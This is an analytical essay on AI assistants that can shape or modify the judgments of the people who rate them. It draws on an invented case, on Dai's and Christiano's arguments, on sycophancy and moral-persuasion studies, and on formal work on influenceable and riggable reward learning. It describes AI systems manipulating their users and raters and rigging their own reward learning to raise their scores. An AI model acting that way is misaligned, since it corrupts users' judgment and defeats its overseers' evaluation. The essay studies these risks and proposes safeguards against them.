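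None of this proves that the original Mara is right. The same table could describe the depressed man, whose recovered self seemed the better judge. Before the drug he would have rated the recovered life at 2, and afterwards he rates it at 10. An assistant would score 94 whether it arranged his treatment or corrupted someone, so the score gives it no reason to find out which it is doing.

### Corruption by AIs that mean well

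Dai divides the danger into two problems. In the first, an AI that is trying to serve people corrupts their values by accident. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, which would take them outside the small region where Dai thinks human values make sense. It could offer pleasures that parts of our motivation can't resist, like much stronger versions of video games and social media. It could also respond to a user's request for a moral argument with one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

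The least obvious route is through trying to learn what people want. An AI that tries one option after another to find what Mara likes best is also, in effect, searching for options she misjudges. The more options it can try, the more likely it is to find one that she rates at 10 for a bad reason. Dai accepts that people would invent new addictions without AI, but expects AI to speed up their invention more than it speeds up our understanding of how to handle them.

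Most of these routes work through situations, temptations and arguments, without altering the brain. Modifications would add a more direct route, since the switch removes the unease that might have made Mara resist a clever argument for neglecting her father.

One reader of Dai's account thought that a good AI would avoid all this without further instruction. Dai evidently believes that corrupting people's values is wrong, so an AI that shared his values would believe it too and wouldn't do it on purpose. The AI would also presumably be much cleverer than Dai, so it would foresee the danger of doing it by accident and take care to avoid it.

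Dai gave two answers. First, many people have never thought about the problem or don't mind it, and under some designs their AIs would be equally unconcerned. Second, caution has drawbacks even for someone who does mind. An AI may face choices that it can't settle alone and can't explain to its user without the risk of corrupting them. A very careful AI may do nothing or make many poor decisions because they seem safe, while a less careful one may corrupt the user despite trying hard not to.

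The reader's argument works for an AI that has adopted a person's dislike of corruption as its own goal, but not for Mara's assistant, whose only goal is a high total. The original Mara would express her dislike of being corrupted by giving the modified life low ratings, but the assistant never receives those ratings. The modified Mara may not share the dislike.

Wei Dai argues that designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe and then try to prove that adding a powerful AI keeps them so. Dai also sees an opportunity for AI to support the reflection that people already use to correct themselves, or for power to pass from humans who are probably unsafe to AIs designed from the beginning to be safe. The second proposal would remove the incentive to change the judge, since the AI would no longer be working to get a favorable verdict. But somebody would have to decide what a safe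 AI should value, and that person's judgment could have the same faults.

### Corruption by other people's AIs

In Dai's second problem, the corruption is deliberate. Many AIs will work for many owners, and an owner can gain by changing what other people value, even if they lose more than the owner gains. A company that sells weekend breaks would profit if Mara stopped keeping her Saturdays free for her father. Its AI could send her articles about burnout among daughters, or a discount on the device.

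Dai thinks that manipulating people is easier than protecting them from manipulation because success is easier to measure. The company's AI can check whether Mara has booked a hotel, keep the messages that worked and drop the rest. Her own assistant has no comparable way to check whether it has protected her. An article about burnout may be accurate and useful to her, and the company may also have chosen it to keep her away from the care home. If her assistant blocked everything that might change her mind, it would protect her from manipulation but also stop her from learning from other people.

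People who are sure of their values have a further advantage. They can tell their AIs to block every message that might change their values, because they don't think they have anything left to learn. Someone who is unsure, as Dai is, can't do that. People without bad intentions might also manipulate others. Dai admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same to him.

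A participant in a related discussion hoped that an AI could recognise philosophy optimised for persuasion. Dai asked how anyone would train it, since the training would need examples people had already sorted correctly. He has imagined a filter that models what an uncompromised version of a person might naturally say and flags anything else. But if the early model is poor, the filter may treat a friend's honest attempt to improve the model as an attack, and the mistake becomes permanent.

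His claim about attack and defence is plausible, though it may be too strong as a general rule. Mara's assistant could find out who paid for a message, or whether the sender is telling other people the opposite, rather than judge every argument on its merits. These checks would catch crude campaigns but miss subtle ones. Another reader thought it more important to prevent a contest between rival AIs from starting. Dai agreed that AIs might learn to merge or cooperate, but expected the terms to reflect who was stronger beforehand.

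### Christiano's preferences on reflection

Christiano doesn't want an AI to chase Friday's ratings either. In the discussion of his essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he said his kind of AI would serve a person's short-term *preferences-on-reflection*. They are short-term because they concern the near future and the AI's next action. "On reflection" means they are idealised, so they can differ from what the person asks for. Christiano includes among them the wish to be well informed and to stay in control.

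An assistant of this kind would see that Mara wants relief tonight, and that if she thought about it, she would also want to know what the switch will do to her view of her father. So it would tell her before she pressed the switch.

Dai suspected that the phrase covered two different ideas. Christiano used narrow preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, to argue that such an AI would be safe, but preferences as broad as acquiring influence over the future to argue that it could compete with less scrupulous AIs. Dai also thought that an AI that respects a user's mistakes would serve the user much less well than one that understands what the user really wants, particularly if hostile AIs are waiting to exploit every error.

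Another participant, riceissa, said that people would often disagree with their reflective selves, which is the point of reflecting, so an AI that served the reflective self might well annoy the actual one. Christiano answered that he used "preferences-on-reflection" to mean something like a person's actual preferences. He regards an idealised process of reflection as the best available way to capture them, but not as a definition, because any particular process could fail. For example, he said his own reflective self might turn out to be selfish and opposed to what he now values.

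The proposal would help Mara on Sunday, because the assistant could warn her while she could still feel the warning's force. By Friday, the assistant would face the old problem of whether the idealised Mara has her guilt.

*Decoupling deliberation from competition* describes conditions in which such thinking might go well. Christiano would like AIs to earn and fight on people's behalf, so that people can take as long as they need to work out what they want. He sees no need to make people much smarter just because it has become possible, and thinks they should change what they dislike about themselves cautiously, "piece by piece". This would slow the loop in which each adjustment makes the next one easier.

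Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit the scheme. People need to hear one another's arguments to think well, but the same conversations let them manipulate each other. He doesn't think this problem goes away once AIs try to do what their users want, and he isn't sure it has a clean solution. He and Dai therefore agree about more than their long arguments suggest.

There is still disagreement about how often people who are safe, comfortable and free to think would go permanently wrong. One commenter on the essay found little empirical support for the idea that this would be widespread. That is a reasonable objection to gloomy predictions about ordinary people, but it is less reassuring about people who can edit their own emotions, because no society of such people has ever existed.

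### What chatbots already do to people's judgments

Dai once wrote that he would love to see empirical evidence of how much of a problem this is. Some now exists, but all of it concerns influence by conversation. The researchers didn't use drugs, devices or anything else to modify the faculties participants judge with, so a person who has talked to a flattering chatbot can still feel guilty when a sister objects. The studies can test whether an AI's behaviour can shift people's verdicts and raise its own ratings at the same time, but they can't show what an AI would do if it could modify those faculties.

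The clearest test is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in Science of sycophancy, or excessive agreement or flattery. The researchers found that 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. They also tested chatbots on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the chatbots sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and others in the study, so current rates may differ.

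Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the endorsing replies moved people's answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with the critical ones:

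| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, presumably because people already had opinions about them, but the wish to make amends still dropped noticeably, by half a point. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain this.

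People rated the flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality in the live chat, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Some described it as objective or fair. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgments just as much.

This comes close to a small version of Mara's story. An AI that told her she had every right to a quiet week would make her surer of herself and less likely to phone her father, and she would rate it highly for doing so. However, the experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from critical replies that made people doubt themselves. Most of the results also concern intentions, and the experiments did not check who later apologised.

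Flattery mostly confirms what people already believe, but two experiments tested whether a chatbot could move people's moral views in a direction its operator chose. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from moral rules and another to argue from consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

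Each chatbot strengthened the kind of moral thinking it argued for and left the other kind roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the average person in the rule-based group leaned more towards rules than about 82% of the other group. Two weeks later, the figure was 70%. The average person in the consequence-based group leaned more towards consequences than about 84% of the other group right after the discussions, and 77% two weeks later. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, and all four would be 50% if the chatbots had no effect.

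Lyu and colleagues take the lasting shift as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments and weren't just being polite to the chatbot. That is likely, although people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered their earlier answers. In a second study, 274 Americans discussed the dilemmas and then gave their opinions of 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never mentioned, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and compulsory vaccination. The rule-based chatbot's effect on moral thinking predicted less willingness to vote for each of the 11, whichever political side it came from. The researchers suggest that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing prefer to leave things as they are. The other chatbot had no consistent effect on votes.

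Citalopram also made people more reluctant to do harm, but it gave them no new reasons for their answers. Someone who had talked to the rule-based chatbot could repeat its arguments to their earlier self, who could follow them and perhaps reject them. The chatbot's effect therefore looks more like learning than modification by the rough test used in Mara's case, even if a company chose the arguments.

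Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that an attacker could shift people's moral judgments with a chatbot that follows a simple rule. Their chatbot argued for leniency if a person had rated a misdeed, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work, above 5 on a nine-point scale of wrongness, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong each discussed four scenarios with this chatbot and four with another that avoided moral topics.

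When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other scenarios hardly changed. The results show that the shifts lasted, but the further movement during the two weeks was too small to be reliable evidence that they grew.

These numbers call for caution because very high and very low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report that extra analyses ruled out this explanation, but a design that sometimes pushed people further from the middle would have been more convincing. Because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence,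 but people can like a chatbot and still know that it is arguing with them. Dai's point about measurement still fits well. The attacker needed one number to know which way to push and a second to know whether it had worked, while the participants had no comparable way to check what was happening to them.

In these two experiments, the researchers told the chatbots what to argue. To see what happens without such instructions, Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated system to study 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation *could* distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For value judgments, the sign was a user handing moral questions over to the chatbot.

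Severe cases were rare, making up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations for each of the three kinds. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. When users asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, the chatbot often gave a firm verdict on the partner's character, and users seldom argued.

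The researchers found no case in this sample where a user's value judgments had become distorted. They warn against taking much comfort from that, because they could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and expressed regret in the same conversation. A person whose judgment had changed completely, like the modified Mara who rates every period at 10, would feel no regret, so this method would miss the change.

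Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with at least a moderate potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. The share was well below average when users showed signs, often regret, that their value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. But it was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because most of them still held those beliefs, so the ratings gave no warning of that harm.

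Whether training makes this worse depends on how developers use such ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger sets. The share of chosen answers that took over the user's judgment stayed about the same as the sets grew, so selecting answers with that model would make such answers neither more nor less common.

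## Objectives and rules meant to protect the standard

A developer who wants an AI to leave its users' judgment alone has to build that aim into the AI's objective, the quantity it tries to maximize. For Mara's assistant, the hard part is deciding whose ratings count once the assistant can change the person who gives them.

### A model in which the evaluator can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapt the standard mathematical model of an AI agent to this problem. In the standard model, the agent acts, the world changes, and one fixed reward function scores each step. Their version, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

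- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, such as whether Mara's father has had a visit.
- Θ (theta) is the set of possible evaluators. Each θ in it stands for everything in a person that affects their judgments, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions the AI can take. For most of their analysis, Carroll and colleagues assume that one of these is to do nothing.
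- *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s* with evaluator θ, leads to state *s′* and evaluator θ′.
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the score that evaluator θ gives to that step.

*T* lets an action change the person as well as the world. *R* lets every evaluator score every step, so the original Mara can rate a week that only the modified Mara would live through.

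Carroll and colleagues argue that writing a single reward function that treats θ as one more fact about the world either amounts to using the ratings of whoever Mara is at the time or leaves open whose ratings to use.

They compare eight ways of settling the question, which they call notions of alignment. The table applies all eight to the invented example with two judges, in which the original Mara rated ten periods of ordinary help at 70 and the modified life at 22, while the modified Mara rated them at 50 and 94. The unanimity rule also needs a baseline, so suppose that either Mara would rate each period without any assistant at 4, for a total of 40.

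| Notion | Whose scores count | Ordinary help | Modification | What the assistant does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | Whoever Mara is in each period | 70 | 94 | Modifies her |
| Final | Whoever she is at the end | 70 | 94 | Modifies her |
| Initial | Whoever she was at the start | 70 | 22 | Gives ordinary help |
| Natural shifts | Whoever she would have become without the assistant | 70 | 22 | Gives ordinary help, if she would never have found the device herself |
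| Constrained real-time | Whoever she is in each period, but the assistant may not alter how she develops | 70 | Ruled out | Gives ordinary help |
| Myopic | Whoever she is now, for this period only | 7 | 4 | Gives ordinary help as long as she is unmodified |
| Privileged | One evaluator chosen by the designer | 70 or 50 | 22 or 94 | Depends on the designer's choice |
| Unanimity | Everyone she could become, each of whom must find the plan at least as good as no assistant | 70 and 50 | 22 and 94 | Gives ordinary help, because 22 is below 40 |

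### How each notion fails

Real-time scoring resembles a recommender system designed to maximize clicks over time. Final scoring is closer to the usual training of chatbots, in which people compare finished answers. By the time they compare them, any flattery in an answer has already affected them.

The two notions agree in the table only because both Maras rate the first period 4. Suppose the original Mara found that period horrifying and rated it −100. The real-time total for the modification would fall to −10, and the assistant would not modify her. Her horror would not count under final scoring, because the modified Mara would still rate the period 4 in retrospect.

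Real-time scoring can even favour a change that every version of a person opposes. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original evaluator gives 5 when the AI does nothing and 0 when it influences them. The influenced evaluator gives 25 and 20 for the same two actions, and stays influenced only while the AI continues to influence them. Both evaluators prefer the AI to do nothing, but the influenced one scores both actions higher. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last earns 185.

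Scoring by the initial evaluator blocks Mara's modification, but it doesn't remove the AI's reasons to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and it keeps doing so after he becomes a poet and hates it, because only his earlier self's evaluation counts. The natural-shifts notion fails in the same way, since without the AI he would have kept wanting to be a poet.

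Initial scoring also depends on when the AI learns a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he later stopped believing the theories by chance, it would try to make him believe them again.

Carroll and colleagues propose the unanimity rule themselves, and among the plans that pass it they pick one that can't be improved for any evaluator without making it worse for another. It is the only one of the eight that guarantees no version of the person will find the AI worse than nothing. But it gives a veto to every evaluator the AI *could* produce, including those it never will. Suppose the modified Mara found reminders about her father tiresome and rated ordinary help at 3 per period, or 30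 in all. That is below 40, so the assistant could no longer give ordinary help, even if nobody ever offered Mara the switch.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They tested a limited list on very small examples, so a notion they didn't test might do better. One of their arguments applies beyond these eight, though. Before an AI influences him, Bob scores each dose of conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Afterwards he scores them at 100 and −100. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges until she is energised and then wants them, and her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the scores and the probabilities of change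 can recommend both.

A rule could still tell the two apart if it used other information, such as whether the new evaluator responds to events better or worse than the old one did. Better responses were a reason to trust the man who recovered from depression. Recording what people think about being changed would also help, though the model can represent this only indirectly. Someone would have to decide which of these facts matter, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can avoid such judgments. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

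### What a short horizon can hide

Carroll and colleagues find that an AI's planning horizon, meaning how far ahead it looks, affects its reasons to influence people in three ways. Shortening the horizon removes plans that take too long to carry out, and it makes influence less worthwhile when there is an initial loss to make up, such as the original Mara's low rating for the first period of the modification. But it can also make the AI overlook later harm. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead chooses a misleading headline because it pleases a reader today, whereas looking further ahead would lead the system to reject it because the reader will trust the site less tomorrow. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

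Lengthening the horizon brings back the other danger, as Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple case with two evaluators, no randomness, and an irreversible change. If the AI can get a higher long-run average score from the changed evaluator than it could ever get from the original, then under real-time scoring, influencing the evaluator becomes the best plan once the horizon is long enough. Mara's case meets these conditions if her device has no off switch, because her average is 10 after the change and 7 without it.

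It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimizing. In 2016 YouTube trained its recommendations to increase the time people spent watching in a whole session. A program like this scores each video partly on what the viewer does afterward, even though picking one video at a time makes it seem short-sighted.

### Asking the parent who gives the easier answer

An AI assistant that doesn't yet know what Mara wants has to learn it, and may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that would limit this influence. Let *h* be the complete history of the AI's actions and observations, and let *P*(*R* | *h*) be the probability the AI then assigns to *R* being the right reward function.

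The learning is *uninfluenceable* if the facts of the environment, which the AI can only discover, settle which reward function is right. In symbols, with μ standing for a possible environment:

*P*(*R* | *h*) = the sum over all μ of *P*(*R* | μ) × *P*(μ | *h*)

In an *uninfluenceable* learning process, the AI's actions can affect how much it finds out about the environment μ, but not which reward function *R* belongs to which μ. A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the AI expects to end up with, averaged over all possible outcomes, is the same whatever plan it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

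One example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent the child asks for advice. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1.

| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say banker or both say doctor, with equal probability | None | Uninfluenceable |
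| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor, and the child knows it | Decides the answer | Riggable |

In the last case, the child asks the mother and "learns" to be a banker. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her. By the banker's measure, asking the mother now scores 9 and asking the father scores 10. By the doctor's measure, the scores are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better on both measures, but the child still asks the mother, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

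Mara's assistant is in the same position if it learns its standard by asking her how much a visit matters. It can ask before or after she presses the switch, and it can predict that she will be easier to please afterward, when she no longer feels guilt.

The assistant might also prefer not to ask. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid world in which a simulated agent could collect money or a stethoscope, and could first walk over to a parent for advice. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The agent had enough information to predict this, but its learning rule treated the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asked. It went straight for the money, scoring 4.9 by its own learning rule but −0.1 by the doctor's measure. A busy assistant that never asks Mara about her father would be doing much the same thing.

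An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides both which side a chess program plays and which side must win for it to get a point, and the two are matched so that the program gets the point by winning. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals so that it gets the point by losing. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process counts as unriggable, but the program will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

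Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the agent's reward on what would have happened without the AI. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing this if its goal is instead to maximise what the person *would have* written if nobody had turned the agent on. Mara's assistant could similarly aim for the ratings she would have given this week if it had never been installed. In the grid world, an agent with this kind of goal went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

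This would remove the assistant's reason to make its judge easier to please. It wouldn't guarantee a good judge, since the standard might be one Mara held on a bad day, or one a man held in the worst week of a depression. It also wouldn't protect her from every change, because a fixed standard can itself call for change, as the poet's did. Applying the standard would also require someone to work out what Mara would have said in a week that never happened.

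Armstrong and colleagues think any learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Mara can correct her assistant on Wednesday, the assistant can influence the correction. Complete protection would therefore require the assistant's designers to get a great deal right before they switched it on.

### The cost of freezing a standard

The case for anchoring a standard to an earlier date has always had to face the risk of lock-in. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, calculate how much an assistant could slow its user down. In their model, numbers represent a user's values (*V*), the assistant's picture of those values (*M*), and the values that would work best in current social conditions (*E*). In the simplest version, with one user and no random changes, two equations describe what happens:

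rate of change of *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

rate of change of *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them with strength α, and experience pulls the user towards *E* with strength *w*. The assistant updates its picture at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures influence, and an assistant could understand someone well without influencing them.

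If conditions drift at a steady speed, the user ends up a constant distance behind:

lag = speed of drift × (α + λ) / (λ × *w*)

The table uses their default values for the drift (0.002 per step) and for *w* (0.05). The distances have no natural unit, so only the comparisons matter.

| Assistant's pull α | Updating rate λ | User's lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | None | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
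| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

Compared with having no assistant, an assistant with the default settings doubles the lag, and one that updates ten times more slowly makes it eleven times as large. If the assistant never updates, λ is 0 and the lag grows without limit. With the default pull, the user would then adjust to only about a third of any change in conditions, however much time they had.

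Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes, usually with 1,000 users. After an extreme change, users with a weak pull recovered quickly, while users with a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants. In the model, people abandon an assistant only when it misunderstands them, and these assistants understood their users quite well, even though both were out of date.

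In another version, society's institutions also move towards what people currently value. Slow users then hold back the institutions, which leaves the users less to catch up with. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people as strongly as people respond to conditions, then by their formula society changes at half the pace that outside pressures alone would produce. Assistants with the default settings reduce the fraction to a third.

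However, the model counts every delay as an error, whether or not it is harmful, because it defines *E* as the right place to be. If most people in Mara's town switched off their guilt and arranged life around not having any, *E* would move towards guiltlessness, and an assistant that reminded her of her old values would look like an obstacle. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that strong anchoring might protect people when society drifts towards something harmful, such as weaker human rights.

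They suggest an assistant that weakens its pull when its user is far from *E* and strengthens it again once the user has caught up. This works in their simulation because the program is given *E*. A real assistant would have to guess it, perhaps from how well its user was getting on with other people. In a town without guilt, that measure would again favour the switch.

### People who change their answers without any modification

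Even an unmodified evaluator's judgements change over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed so that people wouldn't recognise them.

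Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average they changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often when the choice was hard, when they weighed more features, and when they took longer to answer. Careless, random clicking would not produce this pattern, so many who changed their answers were probably struggling with a difficult choice.

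Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models. Of the 404 people, 147 were relatively stable both in their answers and in how they seemed to weigh the features, while 153 were relatively unstable in both. AI programs trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse over time.

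Some participants came to rely on fewer features. An AI should probably follow their earlier choices if they were getting tired, but their later ones if they were working out what they really cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that you can't tell from the choices alone which was happening, and recommend asking people for their reasons. The study lasted days, used invented patients and involved no doctors, so it can't show how much people's moral views change over years.

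These results make it risky to base a standard on a single moment. If Mara gives her usual answer to a hard question 80% of the time, a standard based on one answer will misstate her usual answer one time in five. Asking her on three separate days and taking the majority would reduce that to about one in ten, provided that the same bad mood didn't last all three days. The results also make modifications harder to detect. If Mara answers one question differently after using her device, she might have done so anyway, so identifying a modification would require knowing how much her answers varied before.

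### Trials, delays, reviewers and bans

Developers, doctors and lawmakers could adopt simpler rules without settling any of this. One is a *reversible trial*, which would return Mara to her old settings before anyone asked for her verdict. In the worked example, suppose she tries the modification for three periods. If the assistant asks while the modification is still active, she scores those periods 24, compared with 21 for three periods of ordinary help. If her guilt returns first and she judges as the original Mara did, she scores them 8. The trial would give the assistant this verdict, which its score had left out, and Mara would still remember what the modification was like when she gave it.

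This is probably the most useful of the rules, but it works only if the device's effects can be reversed and nothing important is lost during the trial. If Mara's father dies during the trial, reversing the effects can restore her guilt, but she can no longer make the visits she missed. The rule can also return the decision to someone whose judgment was better with the modification. A depressed man who comes off his medication may again conclude that nothing, including the medication, is worth the effort.

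A *waiting period* between asking for a change and getting it would filter out requests made on one bad evening. It would also give friends time between adjustments to notice a gradual change and say something. In the toy model of falling concern, this means more outside pull for each step of dampening. The delay does much less if nobody talks to Mara during it, because she will make the same choice later. An assistant with a stake in that choice could also use the time to persuade her. The wait should be shorter for a patient in severe distress than for a healthy person who wants less guilt, because the patient suffers while it lasts.

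*Unmodified reviewers* can notice what the modified person no longer notices, as the families of the brain-injured patients did. It would be best for them to check events, such as whether Mara has phoned the care home, because her cheerfulness is no longer good evidence. But reviewers may have their own interests. Mara's sister might object to the switch mainly because she would have to do the visiting herself. If the reviewers' approval counts towards the assistant's score, the assistant also has a reason to influence them. Using several reviewers, some of whom deal with neither the assistant nor the family, would make them harder to influence, but there would be too few suitable people in a town where nearly everyone has the device.

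A *ban on AI proposing modifications* would break the loop where the assistant mentions the switch. The ban is easy to state and fairly easy to check. But the assistant would still benefit if Mara found the device on her own, so it could keep bringing up her father at bedtime or recommend a cheerful podcast whose host uses one. A strict ban would also stop it from telling a depressed man that treatment exists. A better version would let an assistant answer questions and refer people to a doctor, but not promote any particular change.

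Removing the assistant's reward for modifying Mara would help more. One way is to ignore all ratings she gives after a modification. But if the missing ratings count as zero, the assistant loses up to 70 points when she changes, so it has a reason to obstruct even a treatment she needs. If they count as the 7s she would otherwise have given, it scores 70 either way and has no reason to encourage or obstruct a modification. However, its score then no longer depends on what it does for the modified Mara, so it may stop making much effort for her. The developers would need a separate objective for helping her, which would again raise the question of whose ratings to use, though the assistant could no longer gain by creating the person who gives them.

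### UNESCO's recommendation and binding law

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which covers devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. UNESCO asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require explicit consent. It advises against non-medical use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and against employers using the technology to monitor productivity. It also calls for stricter rules for products that could influence behaviour or cause addiction, the provision closest to Mara's case. The recommendation isn't binding, so these protections apply only where a country writes them into law.

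The binding laws that mention the brain mostly deal with information. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the data from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had collected from a former senator. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. Such laws could stop a company from selling a record of Mara's guilt, but they weren't written to stop an assistant from recommending that she get rid of the guilt.

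European Union law comes closer. Its rules for medical devices also cover equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull for non-medical purposes, so makers must show that it is safe. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else. An assistant that hid the care home's calls so that Mara would feel better about the switch might well break this rule, and the harm to her father would count. It probably wouldn't break the rule by truthfully telling her how many users sleep better without guilt, even if it had learned to mention this only because her ratings went up afterwards.
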